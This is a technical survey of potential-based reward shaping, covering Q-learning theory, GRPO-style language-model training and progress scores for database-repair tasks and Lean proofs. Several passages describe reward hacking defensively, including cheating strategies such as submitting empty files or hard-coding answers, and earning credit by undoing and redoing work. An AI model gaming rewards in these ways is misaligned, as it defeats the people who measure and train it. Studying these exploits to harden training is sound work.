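Adding the same number to the potential of every non-terminal state doesn't change how those states rank against each other, but by Wiewiora's result it raises or lowers all the starting value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this matters.

Suppose every estimate starts at the same value Q₀. The first time the agent takes an action that doesn't end the episode, its estimate moves towards R′ + γQ₀, where R′ is the task's reward plus the shaping reward. The estimate rises only if

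R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀

For shaping to guide early exploration, the shaping reward should exceed this threshold for steps towards higher potential and not for other steps. In the repair task with γ = 0.9, the four repairs earn shaping rewards of 0.225, 0.2, 0.175 and 0.15. With Q₀ = 0, the threshold is 0 and all four rewards exceed it. With Q₀ = 2, the threshold is 0.2, so the first attempts at the third and fourth repairs lower their value estimates. With Q₀ = −1, the threshold is −0.1, so a useless undo at the start, which earns 0, raises its own estimate and the agent tends to repeat it.

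Müller and Kudenko correct the mismatch by shifting the potential of every non-terminal state:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b / (1 − γ), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

Here r is the constant reward that the task gives on an ordinary step. The shift adds b to the reward for every step that doesn't end the episode, which removes both Q₀ and r from the comparison. If the task gives a reward of −1 per step and the estimates start at 0, then b = 1 and the reward on these steps becomes 0.

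The correction shifts every potential except at the end of the episode, where the potential must stay at zero. With γ = 0.95 and b = 1, it lowers the other potentials by 20, so the last step brings an extra reward of 20. The best policy is unchanged, but early in training the agent may favor any ending it has found, including a bad one.

Scaling up the potential doesn't solve the problem, because it also increases the deduction on the last step. If Q₀ = 0 and the reward is 0 for ordinary steps and 1 for success, a potential above 1 just before the goal causes the first success to lower the estimated value of the action that reached the goal.

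Researchers sometimes add a constant to the rewards without mentioning potentials. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) treats this as shaping with a constant potential and proposes a reward shift that adapts during training. Müller and Kudenko caution that adding the same constant to the reward for entering a terminal state can change the best policy, so that reward needs separate treatment.

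The first experiment tested how much the starting values matter on a 25 by 25 grid, using V\* as the potential. Agents that started with all estimates at −1 or 1 failed to converge within 100,000 steps, even though the potential was perfect. An agent that started at 0 improved quickly but took much longer to settle, because untried actions had the same estimate as the best ones. Starting with slightly pessimistic estimates of −0.01 solved this.

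In their main grid experiment, the potential was based on the distance to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, they tried starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with different shifts. For each starting value, only the shift that matched the formula led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. When every step gave a reward of −1, the matching shift was again the only one that sped up learning, but the results varied widely between runs. Some agents learned very quickly, while others kept returning to a square where an earlier attempt had run out of time, because the large final reward applied there too.

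Potentials that rise in small steps have another limit. At a positive potential Φ(s), an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward whenever

δ < (1 − γ)Φ(s) / γ

Suppose the potential is a progress function that rises by 0.01 for each of 100 subtasks, and γ = 0.95. Once the agent has completed more than 19 subtasks, finishing another one earns a negative shaping reward. Shifting the potential below zero causes the opposite problem, because small losses of progress earn positive rewards. No constant shift prevents both errors when changes in progress can be arbitrarily small.

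Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem with a potential that grows exponentially with progress. Whether an improvement earns a positive shaping reward then depends on its size, not on how much progress came before. With a base of 32, which they used in their experiments, and γ = 0.95, only improvements above about 0.015 earn a positive reward.

### How much learning shaping can save

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the benefit of shaping through the *reward horizon*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead to identify the best first action from the rewards in every state that the best policy visits. The best plan's return must also exceed its rivals' by enough for the agent to detect the difference despite the noise.

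With only the outcome reward, the repair task has a horizon of 5 from the start, because any shorter sequence of actions earns 0. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences of five actions. When the progress function is used to shape the reward, with γ = 0.9, the best action in every state also has the highest immediate reward, so the horizon is 1 and the agent only has to compare three actions.

Shaping doesn't shorten the horizon this much if progress has to fall before it can rise. If an agent must delete a badly built table before it can build a correct one, the first useful action lowers the potential. The horizon then extends at least to the point where the new table makes up for the loss.

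Laud and DeJong prove a bound for an algorithm that tries every short plan from a state until it can identify the best first action, then moves on to other states. The number of attempts it needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon and depends on the *critical region*, the states that a good policy is likely to visit, rather than on the total number of states. The bound assumes that the algorithm is given the horizon and that the rewards within it indicate the right action. The second assumption fails when the shaping reward is misleading.

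They also tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per attempt. They used a shaping reward that had worked well before and varied how often the agent received it. At longer intervals, the agent got the average of the rewards since it last received one. The table gives the number of attempts before the walker first averaged 11 metres, based on ten experiments per setting.

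| When the agent received the shaping reward | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 |
| Never | 7,000 |

Laud (2004) reports in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that experiments on a grid world with random effects also support the prediction that shorter horizons speed up learning.

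Littman and co-authors (2022) propose that rewards designed for fast learning should create a short effective horizon and a large *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the others. Strict potential-based shaping leaves the action gap unchanged, so it can help only by shortening the effective horizon.

A second theory concerns how much of the task an agent can avoid exploring. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) assume in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that the designer has a rough estimate Ṽ of the optimal values V\*, with V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state s for some number β. A smaller β gives a tighter upper bound on each state's optimal value.

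Their algorithm builds on a method that gives the agent bonuses for rarely tried actions. It uses Ṽ to set the size of these bonuses and to cap the value estimates, rather than adding γṼ(s′) − Ṽ(s) to the reward. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 0.9, and another action earns nothing immediately and leads to a state with Ṽ = 0.2. The value of that next state is capped at βṼ, so if β = 2, the second action can be worth at most 0.4, and the agent soon stops trying it. The agent also stops visiting any states that it could reach only through such actions. If β = 5, the cap is 1, which is too high to rule out the second action.

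Gupta and colleagues measure learning by *regret*, the total return the agent loses during training compared with the best policy. Over T attempts, the main term in their bound grows with the square root of T times the number of states that Ṽ can't rule out. Without shaping, the corresponding bound depends on all the states. Their proof requires a table of states, a known reward function and a fixed maximum length for each attempt.

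An ordinary progress function may not meet this assumption. In the repair task, progress is 0 at the start, where V\* is 0.656, so no β can scale it up to V\*. If progress runs from 0.2 to 1 instead, β = 3.28 is enough at γ = 0.9.

In simulations, Gupta and colleagues made imperfect estimates of V\* by multiplying it by a random factor in each state. Shaping helped most in a maze where the agent started in the middle of a corridor and only one direction led to the goal, because the estimates let the agent ignore the other half. It helped much less in a corridor with no irrelevant half. Capping the values usually helped more than scaling the bonuses. Raising β from 1.2 to 1.5 made little difference, but very large values of β slowed learning.

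### From tables to neural networks

Policy invariance also holds for neural networks, because it is a property of the task, not the learner. The bounds of Laud and DeJong and of Gupta and colleagues don't cover networks, because they apply only to algorithms that learn about each state separately. A network shares parameters across states, so an update in one state can change the estimates for states the agent has never visited.

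Wiewiora's result carries over to neural networks only in a modified form. If the designer adds Φ(s) to the network's output as a fixed term, the errors and gradients are the same as with shaping, and the proof still works. Initially training the network to output Φ is different, because later updates can overwrite what it learned.

Shaped values may also be harder or easier than the original ones for a network with limited capacity to represent. *SUAF* (2026) proves for one approximation method that shaping can increase or reduce the error in the estimated advantages. A potential that predicts returns more accurately isn't necessarily better, because only part of its prediction error affects the comparison between actions.

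The evidence that V\* makes a good potential extends to neural networks. Zou and colleagues trained a network on many versions of Cart Pole, a task in which an agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, and used its value estimates as a potential for poles of new lengths. Agents with this shaping reached the maximum score in 4 updates, compared with 8 for agents that started from the same pretrained network but had no shaping. The potential also sped up learning for networks that started from random weights. These comparisons don't count the training needed to learn the potential, which took 500 rounds with ten tasks each.

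Müller and Kudenko tested their shift with DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. In Cart Pole, which gives a reward of 1 per step, agents learned faster and more reliably with shifts of 0 or below than without shaping. With positive shifts, they scored close to 0. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill and each step gives a reward of -1, agents solved the task reliably only with shifts of 0 and 1, and 1 worked best.

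These results match the formula's prediction about the direction of the shift, though the exact size made little difference in Cart Pole. They may also be partly due to the reward that the shift adds for ending an episode, which is 100 for a shift of 1 at γ = 0.99. Cart Pole usually ends early because the pole falls, while Mountain Car ends early only when the car reaches the goal. The experiments don't separate the effect of this added reward from that of the correction on ordinary steps.

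When V\* is unknown, the agent's current estimate of it can serve as the potential. In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) use that estimate multiplied by a constant η. They prove that this method converges in the tabular case if η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. Because the potential changes during learning, no fixed potential or set of starting values has the same effect.

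Adamczyk and colleagues tested their shaping method with DQN on 40 Atari games. Scores improved by more than 10% in 21 games and got worse in 6. These figures use the best of six nonzero settings of η for each game, which favours the shaped agents over a baseline with a single setting. The best setting overall was about 2, roughly 400 times the largest value for which convergence is proven, so the proof doesn't explain the gains. For a simpler algorithm that learns only state values, they show that their shaping is equivalent to using a higher learning rate with smaller rewards. A similar effect might explain some of the improvement in Atari.

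On harder control problems, shaping sometimes speeds up learning only slightly. Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, used PPO, the policy-gradient method with a critic, to train a simulated humanoid robot to run at commanded speeds. All agents received rewards for matching the commanded speed and turning rate, and penalties for jerky movement, falling and other faults. One group received nothing else. A second also received three scores as direct rewards at every step, for an upright body, a height near 0.6 metres and well-aligned legs. A third instead received shaping rewards based on changes in those scores.

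Jeon and colleagues trained each group ten times and compared the groups on the original rewards only, so that the extra rewards couldn't raise the score. The group with potential-based shaping learned slightly faster and finished slightly higher. Such small gains are less surprising given that the original rewards already gave feedback at every step. Its runs also varied much less, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct rewards and 2.025 for no extra rewards.

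The main advantage of potential-based shaping was easier tuning. Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each extra reward from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Large direct rewards made the robot run worse, especially when they favoured an upright body, because running involves leaning. Potential-based shaping was much less sensitive to the weight. At the tuned weights, the robot's average height was 0.596 metres with direct rewards, close to the target, and 0.639 metres with potential-based shaping.

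In this experiment, Jeon and colleagues used γ = 1 in the shaping formula because they found training unstable with 0.99, but they kept γ = 0.99 for the returns. The shaping was therefore not strictly potential-based, and it included a small direct reward equal to about 1% of the potential at each step. Even at ten times the tuned weight, this direct reward is only about a tenth of the tuned potential, which may partly explain the robustness. The experiment supports rewarding changes in a score instead of the score itself, but it doesn't test the exact formula that guarantees policy invariance.

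## Why group-relative training cancels strict shaping, and what replaces it

Strict shaping speeds up Q-learning because the potential acts as starting value estimates. GRPO and similar methods store no value estimates that a potential could improve. They score each rollout against other rollouts of the same task, and this comparison removes what strict shaping adds. Researchers who want to train language models on partial progress therefore change the shaping formula and lose the guarantee of policy invariance.

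### One reward for the whole rollout

Take a group of rollouts of one task, in which rollout i earns the outcome reward Rᵢ. At γ = 1, with the potential set to zero at the end, the shaping rewards along any rollout add up to −Φ(s₀). The rollout's total reward becomes

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)

All the rollouts start from the same prompt and the same files, so Φ(s₀) is the same for each of them and the group mean falls by the same amount. Subtracting the mean gives

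Rᵢ′ − mean(R′) = [Rᵢ − Φ(s₀)] − [mean(R) − Φ(s₀)] = Rᵢ − mean(R)

Shifting every reward equally doesn't change the standard deviation either, so each token gets exactly the advantage it would have had without shaping. This is true of every batch, however good the potential is.

*CoRPO* (2025) describes the group mean as an estimate of the policy's expected reward. Strict shaping lowers that expected reward by the same constant for every policy, as Yi and Song prove for tasks of limited length, so subtracting the group mean removes the shift. Strict shaping is safe because it changes every rollout's total equally, but that also makes it useless here. In the repair task, an agent that submits after three stages gets a total of 0, the same as one that submits at once.

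### Credit for what follows each step

A finer method credits each step only with the rewards that come after it. The shaping rewards from step t to the end add up to −Φ(sₜ), so

shaped return from step t = original return from step t − Φ(sₜ)

Rollouts of the same task pass through different states, so this term differs between them and subtracting a group mean doesn't remove it. But Φ(sₜ) depends only on the state, which makes it a baseline. For any state s, its average contribution to the policy gradient is

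Σₐ π(a | s) Φ(s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = Φ(s) ∇ 1 = 0

The first equality holds because π ∇ log π = ∇π, and the second because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1. Shaping can change how noisy the gradient is without changing its expected direction.

*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to language models. It shows that, under its assumptions, the log-probability a model fine-tuned on expert answers gives to each token equals a reward plus the change in a state value. Training a policy on these log-probabilities with REINFORCE has the same expected gradient as training it on the reward alone.

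A baseline close to a state's true value reduces noise, but a progress function can be far from that value. When the random agent in the repair task has completed three stages, its progress is 0.75 but its chance of success is 0.236. The average squared weight on an action's gradient, a rough measure of noise, is 0.236 with no baseline, 0.18 with the true value as the baseline, and 0.44 with progress as the baseline. Strict shaping therefore nearly doubles the noise in this state. When all four stages are complete, the chance of success is 0.618, and shaping reduces this measure from 0.62 to 0.38.

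If the policy never succeeds, the original return is always 0, so the expected gradient is zero with or without shaping. Any update from a single batch is then pure noise, even if some rollouts came much closer to success than others.

The derivation requires that each step receive all the rewards that follow it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a counterexample with two tokens and a potential that goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0. If each token receives only its own change in potential, training makes the first token more likely and the second less likely, even though the changes add up to zero. With step-by-step credit, dividing by the group's standard deviation also means the result no longer holds exactly, because the standard deviation depends on the actions in the rollouts. A potential can therefore change the average training update even if its changes cancel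 over a rollout.

### How often a group gives no update

When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome reward gives no training signal, and strict shaping can't supply one. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no success with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. The table gives this probability for three success rates and three group sizes.

| Success rate p | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
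|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the outcome reward also gives no gradient when every rollout succeeds. When all rollouts in a group succeed or all fail, only the KL term, an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model, still updates the policy. All-fail groups are most common at the start of training, while all-success groups become common late, when the policy has less left to learn.

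The formula understates the problem if p is an average over tasks, because some tasks are much harder than others. Hu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.6 Flash eight times on each of 100 software-repair tasks from SWE-smith. It succeeded in 47% of attempts overall but failed all eight attempts on 48% of the tasks. If every task had had a 47% success rate, it would have failed all eight on fewer than 1% of them.

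They also tested this on their own long tasks. They generated 12 versions of the retail database task and ran eight rollouts on each with an untrained 27-billion-parameter model, then eight more with the trained one. All 192 rollouts earned an outcome reward of 0, so none of the 24 groups could have produced an update. But in every group, the rollouts differed in how much of the database they had built.

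A common response is to discard groups that produce no update and sample new ones, as the GRPO variant DAPO does. This keeps every batch informative, but the discarded rollouts still use computing time. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, finding one group with a success takes about 13 groups on average, or just over 100 rollouts. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, compared plain GRPO with DAPO on a chain of four file operations that the untrained model completed about 8% of the time. Plain GRPO made no update in 65% of training iterations. DAPO lowered this to 54%, but generated 5.6 times as many rollouts as it used. Resampling also selects tasks that the policy can already solve sometimes, so the tasks it never solves drop out of training.

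### Keeping the progress score at the end

Hu and colleagues published an alternative in October 2026 that they call progress-potential reward shaping. Progress starts at 0, and the agent receives λ times each change in it, with λ = 0.25. Unlike strict shaping, the method doesn't set the potential to zero when the rollout ends, so the changes add up to the final progress:

R = outcome reward + λΦ(s_T)

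Rollouts in an all-fail group now earn different rewards if they ended with different amounts of progress. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the objective, and explain that a terminal potential of zero would make the group's rewards equal again.

They don't give the whole sum to every token. Each turn receives its own λ times the change in progress, the last turn also receives the outcome reward, and the return for a turn adds up everything from that turn onwards. If s is the state before the turn, its return is

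outcome reward + λΦ(s_T) − λΦ(s)

The last term is the baseline from strict shaping, which does not change the direction of training on average. The expected direction therefore comes from the outcome and the final progress, just as if every turn had received the whole reward R. Step-by-step credit changes only the noise, because progress made before a turn no longer counts towards that turn's return.

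The next choice is what to compare each return with. Suppose two rollouts of the repair task both fail. The table leaves out the factor λ.

| Turn | First rollout | Its return | Second rollout | Its return | Mean at this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | repair | 0.75 | repair | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | repair | 0.5 | undo | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | repair | 0.25 | repair | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | submit | 0 | submit | 0 | 0 |

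Returns tend to shrink towards the end of a rollout because less progress remains to be made. In this example, the average reward for a whole rollout is 0.5. Subtracting that average would give the third repair in the first rollout an advantage of −0.25, although it completed a stage. Hu and colleagues instead subtract the group's mean return at the same turn number, which gives this repair an advantage of 0, the first rollout's second repair +0.25, and the second rollout's undo −0.25.

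Comparing rollouts by turn number still gives some actions the wrong credit. The two rollouts begin with the same action, but it gets +0.25 in one and −0.25 in the other because of what happened afterwards. These errors have to average out over many rollouts, and Hu and colleagues use groups of 24. Turn 3 of one rollout may also come at a very different point in the task from turn 3 of another. An agent that has nearly finished can gain little more progress, so its later turns may get lower advantages than those of a slower agent. This effect is also neutral on average, by the same argument as before.

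The new reward also changes which groups survive filtering. Hu and colleagues still discard groups whose rewards are all equal, but they compare the combined rewards, so an all-fail group stays in the batch if its rollouts ended with different progress. They do this on purpose, but *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) warns that it can also happen by accident, since DAPO software may let the user choose which score to filter on. If the user picks a combined score, the software can keep all-fail groups instead of replacing them, and those groups then train the policy on the added score alone.

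### Ranking rollouts and ranking policies

Under this reward, a rollout that passes always earns more than one that fails. Progress equals 1 whenever the final check accepts the agent's files, so a passing rollout earns 1 + λ = 1.25. A failing rollout earns at most λ = 0.25, which can happen when the agent completes the database but never submits it.

Hu and colleagues conclude that a deterministic policy that maximises one objective also maximises the other. This is correct when a policy's result is certain, since the best such policy simply passes. But a language model samples its actions, and commands can have unpredictable effects, so training compares averages over many possible rollouts. If a policy passes with probability p and its failures end with average progress Φ̄, its expected reward is

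p(1 + λ) + (1 − p)λΦ̄

Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures end with average progress of 0.9. Another passes 20% of the time, but its failures end with average progress of 0.2. With λ = 0.25, the first policy's average reward is 0.125 + 0.2025 = 0.3275 and the second's is 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29, so the first gets a higher reward even though it passes half as often.

Hu and colleagues derive a limit on such reversals. If the two policies pass with probabilities p₁ < p₂, the reward can favour the first only when

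p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 0.25 the right-hand side is 0.2(1 − p₁). The reward can rank a policy that passes 80% of the time above a better one only if the better one's pass rate is less than 4 percentage points higher. The limit is much looser early in training, when p₁ is low. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model completed 3.2% of Hu and colleagues' tasks. If all its failures ended almost complete, it would earn more reward than a policy that passed 22% of the time and made no progress on the tasks it failed.

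Such an extreme is unlikely in tasks where an agent passes by continuing to make progress, but more likely where it must risk finished work to succeed. In the earlier choice between stopping at three stages and running a dangerous command, λ = 0.25 makes the agent stop whenever the command works less than 15% of the time.

A smaller λ tightens the limit, so at 0.05 no reversal can exceed about 5 percentage points. Hu and colleagues used 0.25 in every run and did not tune it. Instead, they measure the strict pass rate and compare it with that of a model trained on the outcome reward alone. This comparison would show whether the distortion had lowered success overall, but not whether a different λ would have worked better.

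### Three rewards that papers call potential-based

Researchers use the word "potential" for rewards with quite different properties. The table shows three such rewards for a failed attempt at the repair task, with γ = 1 and no weighting.

| Action | Progress before and after | Strict shaping | Final progress kept | Credit for gains only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 0 → 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
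| Repair | 0.25 → 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Undo | 0.5 → 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Repair | 0.25 → 0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Submit | 0.5, then the episode ends | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Under strict shaping, the shaping rewards always sum to minus the starting potential, which is 0 here. Keeping the final progress makes the sum depend only on where the agent ends up. Rewarding only gains in progress makes the sum depend on the route too, so an agent that undoes a stage and completes it again is rewarded for it twice.

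Some papers claim the guarantee of strict shaping for a reward that keeps the terminal potential. *PhysEDA* (Yang, 2026) trains a model to place capacitors on a chip. A simulator returns a reward only after the last capacitor is placed. The potential is higher when capacitors are close to the point where the chip's impedance is measured and lower when they crowd together. The paper cites the invariance theorem but leaves the potential of the finished layout in the reward.

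Yang's proof correctly shows that shaping doesn't change the difference in return between two attempts with the same first and last states. But the simulator's reward depends only on the finished layout, so attempts that end with the same layout earn the same reward even without shaping. The model has to choose between different layouts, and the shaping term favours those with a higher potential. Yang lowers the shaping weight to a small minimum during training, which reduces this bias. If the terminal potential had been zero, the shaping would have had no effect on group-relative training with whole-attempt rewards.

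Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, acknowledge more openly that their method relaxes policy invariance to make learning easier, as they say practical methods of this kind do. They train agents to use websites and add a reward of α[P(s′) − P(s)], where P is a progress score that a separate network learns to predict from completed subgoals, and α sets the reward's weight.

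Elsewhere in the same paper, however, they argue that the added reward doesn't bias the best policy, because the main critic learns only from the task's outcome. This critic estimates the chance of success and replaces the group mean as the baseline. But training it only on outcomes weakens their argument, because it then can't cancel the added reward. With strict shaping, a critic trained on the shaped rewards would learn V(s) − αP(s), and the change in its estimate would cancel the added reward at each step. A critic trained on outcomes alone lacks the −αP(s) term.

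Suppose two actions are equally likely to lead to success, but one raises predicted progress by 0.2 while the other leaves it unchanged. One part of Wang and colleagues' two-part method compares the reward with the critic's estimates over a single step, and it gives the first action an extra 0.2α even if the critic is perfect. The other part uses the full return, which still includes the final predicted progress. Both parts can therefore favour actions that raise predicted progress without making success more likely.

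Li and Shi use fixed rules to check each action and give a credit β to an action that makes verified progress. In one of their settings, the agent proves theorems in the proof-checking language Lean and earns β whenever a step reduces the number of statements left to prove. The rules can also penalise bad actions, such as a proof step that produces an error. Li and Shi call the credit for progress a potential, but they don't subtract a matching amount when the number of remaining statements increases.

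Li and Shi also attach the credit only to the tokens of the action that earned it, and normalise it separately from the outcome rewards before combining the two. When every rollout in a group fails, the outcome part is zero, but the progress part can still produce an update. When one rollout succeeds, the separate normalisation prevents the large difference in outcomes from making the smaller differences in progress negligible. When they instead added the same credits and penalties to a single reward for the whole rollout, the agent needed twice as many episodes to reach the success threshold on their four-stage file task.

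Crediting a single action avoids rewarding the mistakes around it, but it can leave useful preparation unrewarded. If an agent inspects the format of the sales records and then removes the duplicates, only the removal earns β. Under Hu and colleagues' method, the inspection also receives credit for the progress that follows it.

Li and Shi present their work as a search for useful signals among the shaping rewards that Ng and colleagues identified as safe. For whole-rollout rewards, that search would find nothing, because no strict shaping reward can create differences within a group. Their credit works because it is not a strict shaping reward, so its safety depends on the rules for awarding it. Unless a separate rule penalises undoing progress, a policy can earn the credit repeatedly by undoing and redoing the same work, as it can with a fixed bonus for each completed stage.

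## Progress measured from checkable states

When a program can inspect the state of a task, it can compute a progress function without any training. The simplest kind measures distance. Ng, Harada and Russell tested shaping on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners and a cost of 1 for every step. Each move had an 80% chance of going the way the agent intended and otherwise went in a random direction. Their potential, as Klassen gives it, was

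Φ(s) = −(distance to the goal) / 0.8

where the distance is the number of squares across plus the number up or down. Dividing by 0.8 turns it into a rough estimate of the remaining steps, which makes Φ an approximation of the optimal value function V\*.

In a second grid, the agent had to collect four flags in a fixed order and then reach the goal, which makes five subgoals. If t is an estimate of the number of steps needed and n is the number of subgoals reached so far, the potential was

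Φ(s) = −t (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

The 0.5 places the agent halfway to its next subgoal. Each subgoal raises Φ by t/5, so Φ is the progress function n/5, rescaled and shifted by a constant. Computing it takes only a counter, but damaged sales records have no counter of completed stages. A program can measure progress on them only if it has something correct to compare them with.

### Creating the answer before the task

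Hu and colleagues solve this by creating correct data first and damaging it afterwards. Each kind of task in their collection, TEV-GYM, has a generator, a program that produces new versions of the task from a random seed and a size setting. For the retail database, the generator works in five steps:

1. It creates a complete, correct set of customers, products and sales, which the agent never sees. It also decides which records to damage later, and how.
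2. It builds a graph of the stages of the work, with arrows from each stage to the stages that depend on it.
3. It writes the correct data out as ordinary files and checks that it can recover the original data from them exactly.
4. It damages the files as planned, for instance by adding duplicates and making category names inconsistent.
5. It writes the agent's instructions and a hidden set of checks for the final result.

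In the retail task's graph, the agent first inspects the source files. It then reconciles the sales records and cleans the customer and product tables, in either order. After that it loads the sales, computes and checks the totals, and writes two summary files.

The damage is reversible, so the agent's files always contain enough information to work out the right answer. For example, in a finance task that Hu and colleagues built by the same method, the company's cash at the end of 2025 is $246 million in the hidden data. The agent finds $239 million in the annual report, $243 million in an amendment to it, $230 million in a quarterly report, and $246 million in the latest entry of a structured data feed. A policy document gives precedence to the latest annual figure in the feed. The generator put wrong figures only where the policy overrules them, so it has the correct answer without solving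 the task.

Generating a new version of a TEV-GYM task typically takes 30 seconds of processor time and no calls to a language model. Most of the work comes earlier, in building a generator for each new kind of task.

### Partial scores and the weakest prerequisite

Each task has a list of *nodes*, conditions that a program can check in the agent's output files. The retail task has nine, including that the files open, the tables have the right columns, the sales records are correct, the links between tables hold, and the totals are right.

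A scorer gives each node v a score c_v(s) between 0 and 1. For tables, the score depends on how many of the agent's records are correct and how many of the correct records it has included. For numbers, the scorer allows a set margin of error. The potential is a weighted sum over the nodes:

Φ(s) = Σ w_v c̃_v(s)

The weights w_v add up to 1. The credit c̃_v(s) is the lowest score among node v and all its direct and indirect prerequisites.

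Suppose the four stages of the repair task have equal weights and the agent has scores of 1, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.

| Stage | Score | Credit with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 1 | 1 |
| Make product names consistent | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Load the sales | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Compute the totals | 0 | 0 |
| Φ | 0.625 without the cap | 0.55 with the cap |

The cap also changes which improvement earns the most. Raising the score for product names from 0.6 to 0.9 adds 0.15 to Φ with the cap and 0.075 without it, because with the cap the loaded sales then earn more credit too. Perfecting the loaded sales adds nothing with the cap and 0.025 without it. With the cap, the agent gains most by fixing the earliest fault, which is usually the right priority when later stages build on earlier ones.

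The cap makes the score coarser. When Hu and colleagues ran their models on the retail task, the rollouts ended on only six levels. They scored 0.05 when the files opened and the table structure was partly right, 0.26 when every table was partly loaded, and 0.69 when the structure and the sales records were complete. The other levels were 0.78, 0.90 and 1. The cap can also hide damage. In the example above, the score for the loaded sales could fall from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing Φ, because the product names already limit the credit to 0.6.

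### Testing the score before training

A language model in training will find ways to earn reward that the designer didn't intend, so Hu and colleagues test each task automatically before admitting it. In one test, the scorer and the final verifier must both give 0 to the untouched files and to the results of 14 cheating strategies, such as submitting empty files, copying the input, or hard-coding the answers for one seed.

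Another test is to compute Φ at each step of a reference solution. Φ must never fall along the way, because a drop would penalize a necessary step, and it must reach 1 at the end. Φ must also lie strictly between 0 and 1 for partly correct work, and fall when the agent destroys something it had completed.

The scorer must also share no code with the final verifier or with the programs that solve the task. If a bug makes the verifier accept a wrong table, the scorer won't necessarily have the same bug, and someone may notice that the two disagree.

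Further tests check for faults in the task itself. Two separately written solvers must produce identical output for every seed, because a difference suggests that the instructions are ambiguous. Breaking whatever earns a part of the reward must lower that part, because otherwise the scorer may be crediting the wrong thing. Rewriting a correct answer without changing its meaning must not change its grade.

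These tests are unusually thorough, but they cover only one reference solution and the cheating strategies that somebody thought of. Coding agents also helped write the specifications, solvers, verifiers and scorers, so the same misunderstanding could appear in all of them even though their code is separate. The human authors reviewed each specification, which reduces this risk.

### Counting goals in a proof

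A program can also check the state of a proof in Lean. The statement to prove is the first *goal*. *LeanTree* (2025) explains that each *tactic* is a command that usually solves a goal or replaces it with one or more simpler ones, and that the proof is finished when no goals remain. The number of open goals therefore seems like a natural measure of the work left.

Li and Shi illustrate this with an algebra problem from MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The number of remaining goals falls from 3 to 2, 1 and 0, and each decrease earns a credit. Used as a progress function, the same count would give progress values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

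Good tactics can also raise the number of goals. A common way to prove that two statements are equivalent is to prove that each implies the other. Lean's *constructor* tactic replaces the single goal with these two, as *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes. A proof by induction likewise splits into a base case and an inductive step. The same paper excludes induction from its analysis because the base case is often trivial while the inductive step is substantial. In such a proof, solving the base case would halve the number of goals but leave almost all the work to do.

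Some tactics open goals that are not parts of the current one, a distinction that *ImProver 2* (2026) defines formally. The most important is *have*, which introduces an intermediate lemma. According to *Bourbaki* (2025), Lean can check such a lemma separately, and the original goal doesn't strictly require it. Finding the right lemma may be the main idea of a proof, yet stating it as a new goal raises the goal count by one.

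If the agent receives the full change in the count, it loses credit when it states the lemma and regains it when it proves the lemma. Li and Shi's method gives credit only when the count falls, so the agent loses no credit for stating the lemma and gains credit for proving it. An agent could then gain credit by stating and proving trivial lemmas.

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tests a reward based on the number of goals before and after each tactic. The model did slightly worse with it than with a reward based only on success or failure. However, only successful proofs received the goal-count reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would help in groups where every proof attempt fails.

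### Finding the first error

Lean also checks whether each tactic is valid, regardless of how it changes the number of goals. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used these checks to train two models that write whole proofs in one go. If the proof succeeds, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all those after it score −0.1 each.

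Kim and Yun give the lower score to tactics that follow an error, even if Lean reports no error in them, because the model wrote them as a continuation of an invalid proof. This can be too harsh. If a proof splits into two independent goals, an error in the first doesn't make the work on the second wrong.

To turn the scores into advantages, Kim and Yun subtract the group's success rate and apply the result only to the first token of each tactic, which usually names the tactic. They add this to the ordinary GRPO advantage for the outcome. When every proof in a group fails, the success rate is 0, so valid tactics get −0.05 and the others −0.1. The model still receives an update, but it discourages every tactic the model tried, especially the invalid ones.

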